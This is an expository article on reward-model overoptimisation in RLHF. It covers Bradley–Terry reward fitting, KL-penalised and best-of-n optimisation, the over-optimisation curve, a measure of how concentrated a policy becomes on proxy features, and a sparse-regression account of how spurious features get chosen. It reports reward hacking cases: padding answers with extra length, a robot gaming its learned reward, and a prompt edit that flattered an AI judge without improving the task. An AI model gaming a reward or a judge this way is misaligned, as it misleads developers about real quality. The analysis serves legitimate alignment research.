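# How repeated optimisation against a learned reward model concentrates on a few proxy features

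## Learned rewards and the ways of optimising against them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers first collect judgements in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This score, called the learned reward, stands in for the true reward, which is whatever the developers want the answers to achieve. They can usually check the true reward only imperfectly, for instance through expert review. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish RLHF from training on rewards that a program verifies, such as unit tests for code, where developers don't need to fit a reward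 model to comparisons.

The learned reward diverges from the true reward because it rises with anything that accompanied approval in the training data. This includes accuracy, but often also length, tidy layout and a confident tone. Length, layout and tone are examples of proxy features, which raise the learned reward because they used to accompany quality. Heavy optimisation can increase a proxy feature well past the point where it indicated quality, and a few such features may account for most of the rise in the learned reward. When this happens depends partly on the learned reward and partly on the optimisation method.

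### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the results of paired contests into ratings. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\right)}$$

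Suppose the two answers score 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that the rater picks the first. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so here it is 0.20 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the second.

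The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the same judgement equally well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy whenever they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This ambiguity does not harm optimisation, but it means that a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects.

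A more troublesome ambiguity concerns answers unlike any in the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data. The choice of comparisons matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

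Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models trained on the same preference data differ. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter versions averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining seeds ranked the same 16 candidate answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. Their rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the language model away from its starting point. Reward models with similar held-out accuracy can therefore lead an optimiser to favour different answers.

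Disagreement in raw scores is weaker evidence than disagreement over which of 16 candidates is best, because some of it could come from the harmless per-prompt offset, which cannot change a model's choice. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with a shared frozen base and identical training data scored the same answers differently, with a mean variance above 4.

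### Optimising under a KL penalty

The language model before optimisation is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where "policy" means the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. Developers want higher scores but do not want to lose what the reference policy can already do, so they penalise distance from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's answers of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The objective is then

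$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Its inverse, $\lambda = 1/\beta$, measures optimisation pressure: the larger $\lambda$, the more strongly the score shapes the output. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal because the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when the KL divergence is zero, and this happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

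Optimisation multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a plain one that the reference policy gives 90% of the time and an elaborate one that it gives 10% of the time. If the elaborate answer scores one point higher, its probability rises to 23% at $\lambda=1$, 86% at $\lambda=4$ and more than 99.9% at $\lambda=10$. With enough optimisation pressure, a small systematic preference in the reward model therefore makes the preferred answer nearly certain, even though the score difference stays the same.

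Real training only approximates this solution. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers, scores them, subtracts the penalty $\beta\log[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$ from each score, and makes many small changes to the model's weights. Some experiments drop the penalty. The optimal policy would then put all probability on the top-scoring answer, and the number of steps and PPO's limit on the size of each step restrict how far the policy moves towards it.

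### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ needs no training. The system draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, so $n$ plays the role of $\lambda$. With $n=1$, the output is a single sample from the reference policy.

A short calculation shows how far this moves the output distribution. Give every answer a position $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of reference answers that score no higher. One random draw has a uniformly distributed position. The best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. For the best of $n$, $\mathbb{E}[\log u]$ is $-1/n$, which gives

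$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

That comes to about 1.8 for $n=16$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 for $n=60{,}000$. Divergence gets expensive quickly.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers used it as the exact value. The paper's counterexample to exact equality has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As $n$ grows, the true divergence stays below $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1, which makes the same answer unlikely to appear twice among the draws. Long free-form answers often meet this condition at moderate $n$, unlike one-word answers.

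Best-of-n differs from penalised training in two ways. First, it uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change which answer it selects, whereas under a KL penalty the doubling has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Second, it can return only answers sampled from the reference policy. If one in a thousand of those answers exploits a flaw in the reward model, a sample of 16 contains at least one such answer 1.6% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 does 63% of the time.

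### What gets repeated

"Repeated optimisation" can refer to three processes, and they accumulate their effects differently.

In ordinary RLHF, developers freeze the reward model and update the policy many times. Each batch of answers comes from the latest policy, so the changes accumulate. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) note in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the frozen reward model then has to score answers that look less and less like its training data.

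Selection against a frozen scorer does not change the model's weights. The effects of best-of-n sampling do not accumulate, even over a thousand prompts, because every draw comes from the same reference policy. The effects of revising the standing instructions do accumulate, because edits that raise the score are kept and influence every later answer. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production case in which one such edit raised the pass rate that an AI judge gave to a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edited prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

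Retraining the reward model changes what the policy is optimised for. In the procedure Wolf and colleagues describe, the latest policy writes pairs of answers in each round and raters label them. The developers either add these labels to those from earlier rounds or discard the earlier ones. They then train a new reward model and optimise again, starting from either the original policy or a later one. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, this reduced exploitation of the reward but did not eliminate it.

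### The over-optimisation curve

Developers had often seen a policy's score climb while its answers got worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It had been impractical to measure because tracking the true reward throughout a training run takes an enormous number of human judgements. They replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, and optimised policies against these models with PPO and with best-of-n.

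The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, Gao and colleagues described the gain in gold score as

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

For best-of-n, the peak therefore falls at $d = a/(2b)$, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. The best-of-n form was chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested as an advance prediction at $n$ up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their decline began later. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

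KL divergence is of limited use for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and a policy can also change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. It acted like stopping early, although the authors warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

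Later work found similar curves for direct alignment methods, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these curves, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score at any $n$ up to 8,192 grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. More data therefore raises the peak, but each further improvement needs many times more comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

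The true reward does not always decline. Gao and colleagues analyse the case where the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of every gain in score is real and half is noise, but the true reward never falls. It falls only when the errors are tied to the answers the optimiser favours. Wahi also cites results for selection methods in which the true reward improves throughout, drops at once, or drops and later recovers. The gold model is a simplification too. It is itself a reward model, so these experiments cannot show any gap between its score and what people want.

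The curve also doesn't show what went wrong, because it records only the average learned reward and average gold reward for each policy, and the gap between them could have many causes. Gao and colleagues discuss answer length as an illustration. A reward model might learn that longer answers are always better from data in which they usually were, or length and quality might share a cause such as informativeness. They also mention overlong answers from other experiments, but their curves do not break the gap down by feature. Aouad and colleagues predict the height of the peak with a theory that includes no features, only answers with independent random rewards, and it still matches the growth they measured. Two training runs could produce the same curve, one because its answers doubled in length and the other because of hundreds of small unrelated errors. Only the first shows concentration,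 in which a few features account for most of the gain in learned reward, and telling the two apart requires measuring the answers themselves.

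## What concentration on a proxy feature means

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a feature as a function $\phi(x,y)$ that maps a prompt and an answer to a number measuring some interpretable surface attribute, such as the answer's word count or how confident it sounds. An analyst picks a finite list of features, $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, and this choice affects both which features count as spurious and how concentrated a policy looks.

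### Proxy features and spurious features

A feature is a proxy feature only if the learned reward rises with it. To measure this, we find the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the learned reward on a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues call the weights the linear reliance of the reward on the features. They also give a version that compares only answers to the same prompt, so that a per-prompt offset in the scores cannot change the weights. We write $w_i$ for the weight of feature $i$ in that version. If word count has a weight of 0.009, then among answers to the same prompt that match on the other features, 100 extra words go with about 0.9 extra points.

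Whether a feature is spurious depends on the true reward, $R(x,y)$. Feature $i$ is spurious on the audit distribution if knowing it adds nothing to the expected true reward once the prompt and the other features are known:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x,(\phi_j)_{j\neq i}]$$

Length, for example, can be tested by comparing answers to the same prompt that match on every other listed feature. If the long ones are no better or worse on average than the short ones, length is spurious. A spurious feature isn't a proxy feature if it doesn't affect the reward model's score, and a proxy feature that raises the score may have some real value.

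Whether a feature is labelled spurious or informative can depend on which other features are on the list. Suppose readers care only about the number of correct facts, and answers with more of them tend to be longer. Length is spurious if the number of correct facts is on the list, but informative if it isn't, because length then helps predict how many correct facts an answer contains.

A feature can count as spurious merely because it is redundant. If a list of features includes word count, sentence count and words per sentence, any two determine the third, so each counts as spurious even if readers care a great deal about length. Lamparth and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. They concede that text can easily violate this requirement, since a very short answer has little room for exclamation marks.

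### Why preference data cannot settle which features are spurious

The definition depends on the true reward, but preference data contain only choices. Suppose that in the training answers every extra correct fact comes with exactly 50 extra words. A reward of one point per fact and a reward of one point per 50 words then give the same score difference for every pair, so they fit the data equally well, however many such comparisons there are. Optimising against them can produce different answers, because padding raises only the word-based reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the same ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run right when the goal was to get the coin.

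Features in real data rarely line up so perfectly, but a strong correlation can be enough. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, with labels generated from a known true reward. The learned rewards picked the preferred behaviour in 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons. The policies trained on them did badly:

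| Task | Held-out accuracy of learned reward | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, so the robot could raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This policy averaged 277 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward averaged 124 under the same measure. The failure therefore came from the learned reward, not from the reinforcement learning.

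Preference data contain some evidence about which features are spurious. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and velocities that the true reward ignored in the reaching task, the policy improved drastically and held-out accuracy rose slightly. But across their experiments, accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performed. Robot states are also much simpler than text, so these success rates are weak evidence of how large the problem is in language models.

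If human raters favour confident answers, collecting more of their choices will confirm that preference but won't show whether the developers want confidence. Finding that out requires other evidence, which researchers could get by editing an answer to change only its tone and then checking its quality independently.

### Shares of the gain

Concentration is about where the rise in learned reward came from, so an analyst can measure it before deciding which features are spurious. Let $\Delta_i$ be the drift in feature $i$, meaning its average under the optimised policy minus its average under the reference policy. The gain in learned reward then splits into

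$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\Delta_i + e$$

where $e$ is the part that the listed features don't explain. The contribution of feature $i$ is $c_i = w_i\Delta_i$. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing if the policy leaves it alone, and one with a tiny weight can dominate if it drifts far enough.

When all contributions are positive, each feature's share is $s_i = c_i/\sum_j c_j$, and the effective number of features is

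$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Suppose answers grow by 200 words and each extra word adds 0.009 points to the reward, for a total of 1.8 points, while bullet points and confident tone add 0.1 points each. The three features' shares of the explained gain are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The squares of these shares sum to 0.815, so $N = 1/0.815 \approx 1.23$. If each feature had contributed a third, $N$ would be 3. Concentration means that both $N$ and the unexplained part $e$ are small. If $e$ were three quarters of the gain, an $N$ of 1.23 would describe only the remaining quarter.

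Ecologists use the same formula to count the effective species in a community, and investors use it to count the effective positions in a portfolio. In an example from *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), a forest with 900 trees of one species and 100 of another has about 1.2 effective species. The formula's reciprocal is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration, which *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) says ranges from $1/N$ for $N$ equal firms to 1 for a monopoly.

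Squaring the shares is a convention, and it gives small shares little influence. The Hill numbers, the wider family of measures that ecologists use, also include the number of features that contribute anything (3 in the example) and one divided by the largest share (1.11). The choice of measure matters most when many features each contribute a little. Four features with equal shares give $N=4$. One feature with half the gain and 500 features with 0.1% each also give $N$ of almost exactly 4, though the two policies need very different repairs. The largest share is therefore worth reporting alongside $N$.

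The formula fails when some contributions are negative, which happens when a policy gives up something the reward model rewards to get more of something else. If length adds 3 points and a loss of clarity lowers the reward by 1, the shares of the net gain are 1.5 and −0.5, and the formula gives 0.4 features, which is meaningless. The simplest remedy is to compute shares among the positive contributions only and report the losses separately. In this example, that gives $N=1$, with a loss of 1 point against a gross gain of 3.

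*High-dimensional covariance matrix estimators on simulated portfolios with complex structures* (2024) measures a portfolio's leverage, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, alongside the sum of their squares. Leverage is also useful for shares of the net explained gain. It is 1 when no share is negative and 2 in this example. High leverage is a sign that large gains and losses are cancelling out.

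### How concentration differs from its neighbours

Concentration describes only how much each feature contributes to the rise in learned reward, while over-optimisation concerns what happens to the true reward, so either can occur without the other.

Reward hacking has at least two formal definitions. In one, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. The paper proves that when every stochastic policy is available, a pair is unhackable only if the two functions order all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable, however many features it relies on.

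*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking by a threshold, the true reward that a base policy achieves. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that threshold. By this definition, a policy that doubles the length of its answers and makes them slightly more useful has concentrated on length but is not hacking.

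Loss of output diversity means that the answers have become more alike. A policy can concentrate on length without making its answers uniform, for example by adding 200 words of varied material to each one. It can also settle on one template that improves ten features equally, which removes variety even though $N$ is 10.

A sparse parameter change alters only a few of the network's internal weights, which is different from concentrating on a few features of its answers. Changing a few weights could alter many features, and making answers longer could involve small changes to millions of weights.

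Harm depends on which features rise and what happens to the others, as well as on how many there are:

| | Real features | Spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Answers contain fewer arithmetic errors and otherwise change little. Concentrated and usually helpful. | Answers double in length through padding. Concentrated, and harmful if the padding crowds out useful content. |
| Many | Accuracy, relevance and clarity each improve. Spread out and helpful. | Hundreds of small quirks of the reward model each add a little. Spread out, and possibly as harmful as padding. |

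Concentration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. Even the "few, real" cell isn't always safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a house-cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic rewards something the owner really wants, but it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as much. If the proxy also rewards cleaning the bedroom, it never ranks one choice of rooms above another that the owner values more.

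Concentration in the "few, spurious" cell isn't always harmful either. By definition, the true reward doesn't depend on a spurious feature within the audit distribution, so adding a polite closing line, for example, may do no harm. Concentration becomes harmful when the policy neglects real features in favour of the spurious one, or pushes the spurious one far beyond the range in which it was neutral.

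### Hard cases

Length is hard to classify as spurious or not because readers sometimes want longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues note that a longer answer can be more comprehensive, but that length also reflects hedging, flattery and padding. Under their all-or-nothing definition, a feature with any independent value is "structurally relevant" rather than spurious, so length would usually count as structurally relevant. They accept that this is conservative, because their method can miss a harmful shift towards longer answers.

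A finer list of features would help separate added substance from padding, for example by replacing word count with the number of distinct correct points and the number of words per point. Lengthening an answer from 100 to 300 words may also help readers even if lengthening it from 300 to 900 doesn't, and an audit can't detect this difference unless its distribution includes 900-word answers.

Suppose a grading program gives credit only when the final answer appears in a box. The reference policy solves 60% of problems and uses the box half the time, independently of whether it is right, so it scores 30%. If training makes it use the box every time, the score doubles to 60%. One feature supplies the whole gain, so $N=1$, although the policy solves no more problems than before. This concentration is not a failure. Whether the box is a spurious feature depends on what the developers want. It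 doesn't help a reader who can find the answer anyway, but it does help software that has to extract the answer.

The shares can also depend on the order in which the features are counted. Suppose that in the same case training also raises the share of problems solved to 80%, so that the score rises by 50 points in total. Counting the format change first gives it 30 points and better solving 20. Counting better solving first gives it 10 points and the format change 40. $N$ is 1.92 in the first order and 1.47 in the second. The gain has no unique split because the features multiply each other's effect. A weighted sum of features avoids the choice of order, but it only approximates the score, which is one of several problems in estimating shares from data.

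The feature list can also count one habit twice. If the analyst in the earlier example replaces length with word count and sentence count, and each takes half of its 0.90 share, $N$ rises from 1.23 to 2.44. The policy hasn't changed. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of diversity measures, gives a correction that takes a similarity $Z_{ij}$ between each pair, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical:

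$$N_Z = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} s_i Z_{ij} s_j}$$

Two equal features with similarity $z$ then count as $2/(1+z)$ features. Setting $z=0.9$ for words and sentences, and 0 for the other pairs, brings $N$ back down to 1.29. The analyst has to choose $z$, and omitting the correction amounts to setting every similarity between different features to zero, which overstates diversity whenever they overlap. Correlation is one candidate for $z$. *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification* (2008) derives an effective size for evenly spread investments, which is also $2/(1+z)$ for two assets with correlation $z$. But two features that correlate in the reference policy's answers may stop correlating under optimisation, as facts and words do when a policy learns to pad its answers.

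There is no such correction when the feature list counts two habits as one. If a single "formatting" score covers both headings and bold text, the shares don't show which one the policy adopted, and $N$ is too low if it adopted both. Telling them apart requires a list that scores headings and bold text separately.

These choices can reverse a comparison. *Entropy and Diversity* uses counts of butterflies from an Ecuadorian rain forest. If every species is treated as wholly distinct, the canopy has 3.7 effective species and the understorey has 3.2. If species of the same genus count as half similar, the canopy falls to 2.4 and the understorey only to 2.8, because most of the canopy's butterflies belong to one genus. The ranking of two policies can reverse in the same way, so their effective numbers are comparable only when the analyst uses the same feature list and the same similarities for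 both.

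## How a reward model comes to rely on a few features

A feature contributes to the gain in learned reward only if the reward model gives it weight, so concentration can begin before anyone optimises a policy. A reward model has to predict raters' choices from many overlapping attributes, and different combinations often predict them about equally well. Statisticians face the same problem in regression, where they predict a number from many candidate variables. For a few simple regression algorithms, they have worked out exactly which variables get chosen. This section uses those algorithms as a model of reward-model training, but neural networks differ from them in important ways, so the comparison needs testing.

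### Four algorithms for choosing features

Suppose we predict quality $q$ with a weighted sum of features, each scaled to mean zero and variance one. The residual is $q$ minus the current prediction. A feature's inner product with the residual is the average of their product over the data, and it is large when the feature tends to rise and fall with the residual.

Matching pursuit starts with every weight at zero, so the residual is $q$ itself. As Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, describes it, each step does the following:

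1. Compute every feature's inner product with the residual.
2. Select the feature whose inner product is largest in absolute value.
3. Add that inner product to the feature's weight, and recompute the residual.

Orthogonal matching pursuit selects features by the same rule but then refits the weights of all features selected so far by least squares. After the refit, the residual has an inner product of zero with every selected feature, so the algorithm never selects one twice. It also never discards one (Painter-Wakefield and Parr, 2012, *Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Reinforcement Learning*), although a refit can set a selected feature's weight to zero.

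Forward stagewise regression also selects the feature with the largest inner product, but changes its weight by only a small amount $\epsilon$, such as 0.01, before choosing again. It can easily take thousands of steps to reach a model with tens of features (Tibshirani, 2014, *A General Framework for Fast Stagewise Algorithms*). If one feature has a clear early advantage, the algorithm updates its weight many times in a row, then tends to alternate between features.

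The lasso is an optimisation problem rather than a sequence of steps. It chooses weights to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(q-\sum_i w_i\phi_i\big)^2\Big] + \theta\sum_i |w_i|$$

where $\theta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero with the same force $\theta$ however small the weight is. If a feature's inner product with the residual is smaller than $\theta$, its weight therefore stays at exactly zero. As $\theta$ falls, weights become nonzero one at a time. Ridge regression penalises squared weights instead, so its pull fades as a weight approaches zero. Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, show the contrast on data from 442 diabetes patients, where all the ridge weights become nonzero at once.

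On the diabetes data, stagewise regression and the lasso give identical results until the eighth of ten variables enters. Hastie, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso*, explain why the two methods agree and when they differ. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The L1 path length is the sum of the absolute values of all changes to the weights along the way, so a weight that rises to 1 and returns to 0 adds 2 to the path length and nothing to the norm. Hastie and colleagues prove that the lasso reduces squared error as fast as possible per unit of L1 norm, and that stagewise regression, in the limit of tiny steps, does so per unit of L1 path length. Both results concern only the next small move. If no weight on the lasso path turns back towards zero, the norm and path length are equal and the two methods give the same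 results.

### A feature that wins by combining two others

Let true quality be $q = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is an answer's accuracy and $x_2$ its clarity, independent and each with variance one. A third feature is the polish of the layout,

$$s = \frac{x_1+x_2+d}{\sqrt3}$$

where $d$ is independent noise with variance one. Careful writers produce polished layouts, but so do people who simply like formatting, and $d$ stands for that taste. Once accuracy and clarity are known, polish adds nothing to expected quality, so it is spurious.

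Greedy selection takes it first all the same. The inner product of $s$ with quality is $2/\sqrt3 \approx 1.155$, against 1 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, because $s$ carries part of both. Orthogonal matching pursuit then proceeds as follows, with the tie at the second step broken in favour of $x_1$:

| Step | Feature selected | Fitted model | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 2 |
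| 1 | $s$ | $\tfrac23(x_1+x_2+d)$ | 0.67 |
| 2 | $x_1$ | $x_1+\tfrac12(x_2+d)$ | 0.50 |
| 3 | $x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ | 0 |

If training stops after one step, the model gives a unit of formatting taste the same reward as a unit of accuracy, and a policy can raise its score through $d$ alone. Yet $s$ was the right choice for prediction. The best model that uses only $x_1$ has an error of 1, so a developer who compared one-feature models on held-out data would prefer the one that uses the spurious feature $s$.

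Orthogonal matching pursuit sets the weight on $s$ to zero if it runs to the end and the labels have no noise. Matching pursuit moves the weight toward zero more slowly because it never refits. It cuts the weight by a third every three steps, from 1.155 to 0.770 and then to 0.513.

The lasso also starts with $s$. When the weight on $s$ reaches 0.366, all three features have the same inner product with the residual. From then on, the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together towards 1 while the weight on $s$ falls, reaching zero only when the penalty does. Stagewise regression follows the same path up to 0.366 but then holds the weight on $s$ there. It cannot lower a weight until the feature's inner product with the residual is negative and the largest in magnitude. In this example, that happens when the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ have each reached 0.732.

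At that moment stagewise regression has an L1 norm and a path length of 1.83, and a squared error of 0.051. The lasso solution with the same norm has an error of 0.014. But at a path length of 1.83, the lasso's error is still 0.187, because some of that length comes from reversing $s$. Hastie and colleagues' theorem describes this difference. A learner that makes small greedy changes tends not to undo early ones, so it keeps $s$ for longer.

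### When selection finds the right features

Whether a spurious feature can intrude depends on how well the relevant features reproduce it. To apply Tropp's exact recovery condition, take each irrelevant feature, find the weighted sum of relevant features that comes closest to it, and add up the absolute values of the weights. If the total is below 1 for every irrelevant feature, orthogonal matching pursuit selects only relevant ones and recovers the target exactly. In matrix form, with the relevant features as the columns of $\Phi$ and $\Phi^+$ as its pseudo-inverse, the condition is

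$$\max_{\psi}\ \lVert \Phi^{+}\psi\rVert_1 < 1$$

where $\psi$ ranges over the irrelevant features.

The proof starts from the fact that, as long as the algorithm has selected only relevant features, the residual is a combination of relevant features. An irrelevant feature's inner product with the residual is then a weighted sum of the relevant features' inner products with it. If the absolute weights add up to less than 1, that sum cannot exceed the largest of those inner products, so the algorithm selects a relevant feature again.

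For polish, the closest weighted sum is $x_1/\sqrt3 + x_2/\sqrt3$. The weights add up to 1.155 and the condition fails.

The lasso has a similar test, the irrepresentable condition (Zhao and Yu, 2006, *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*). It multiplies each of the same weights by the sign of that relevant feature's true effect, adds the results, and requires the absolute value of the total to be below 1. Accuracy and clarity both have positive effects, so the total is again 1.155, the same number that put $s$ ahead at the first step, and both conditions are violated. The three figures are equal because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and count equally towards quality.

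The tests can disagree if quality is defined differently. If quality were $x_1 - x_2$, its inner product with polish would be zero, and neither method would select polish. The irrepresentable condition then gives a total of 0 and passes, but Tropp's condition still gives 1.155 and fails, because it covers every target that the relevant features can form. Tropp proves a partial converse, which is that when the condition fails and sparse representations are unique, orthogonal matching pursuit fails on at least one of these targets. In this example, it fails on $x_1 + x_2$.

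If quality were $3x_1 + x_2$, orthogonal matching pursuit would select $x_1$ first, because $x_1$ scores 3 and $s$ scores 2.31. It would then select $x_2$ and never select $s$. The lasso would select $x_1$, then $s$, because its penalty keeps the weight on $x_1$ below its full value and leaves part of $x_1$ in the residual, which $s$ can partly fit. Zhao and Yu attribute the lasso's failures to this over-shrinkage.

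Noise in the labels makes the problem permanent for the lasso. In the worked example, once all three features are in the model, the weight on $s$ is $0.464\,\theta$, so any penalty strong enough to suppress noise also keeps $s$. Zhao and Yu simulated a nearly identical case with 1,000 observations, in which the third feature was two-thirds of each relevant feature plus a third of a noise term. When quality was $2x_1+3x_2$ plus noise, the lasso selected the irrelevant feature first and never returned its weight to zero. When quality was $-2x_1+3x_2$ plus noise, a suitable penalty removed it. More data would not have fixed the first case, because it violates the irrepresentable condition. Zhao and Yu prove that, apart from a technicality at the boundary, the lasso reliably finds the right features in large samples only if that condition holds.

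The condition is hard to meet. Both methods are sure to succeed with $m$ relevant features if every correlation between features is below $1/(2m-1)$. This limit is 0.33 for two relevant features and 0.053 for ten. The correlation between polish and accuracy is 0.577, which is above both limits. Correlations above the limit don't guarantee failure, so Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each setting and counted how often the condition held. It always held with 8 features of which 1 was relevant. With 256 features, it held 19.5% of the time when 32 were relevant and never when 64 were. Random matrices are not preference data, but text features such as word count, number of headings and number of list items surely overlap a good deal, and a reward model can use far more than 256 features.

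Greedy choices are also unstable. Hesterberg and colleagues note that a small change in the data can make stepwise regression select a different variable, after which all its later choices may differ. This instability may be one reason Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models so often preferred different answers despite similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, though their experiment didn't test this.

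### Neural networks are neither greedy nor sparse

Gradient descent adjusts all of a neural reward model's weights at every step, whereas stagewise regression adjusts one feature's coefficient at a time. The finished network therefore has few weights that are exactly zero. The loss function doesn't cause this difference, since the Bradley–Terry model is logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features, and Hastie and colleagues extend stagewise regression to logistic regression.

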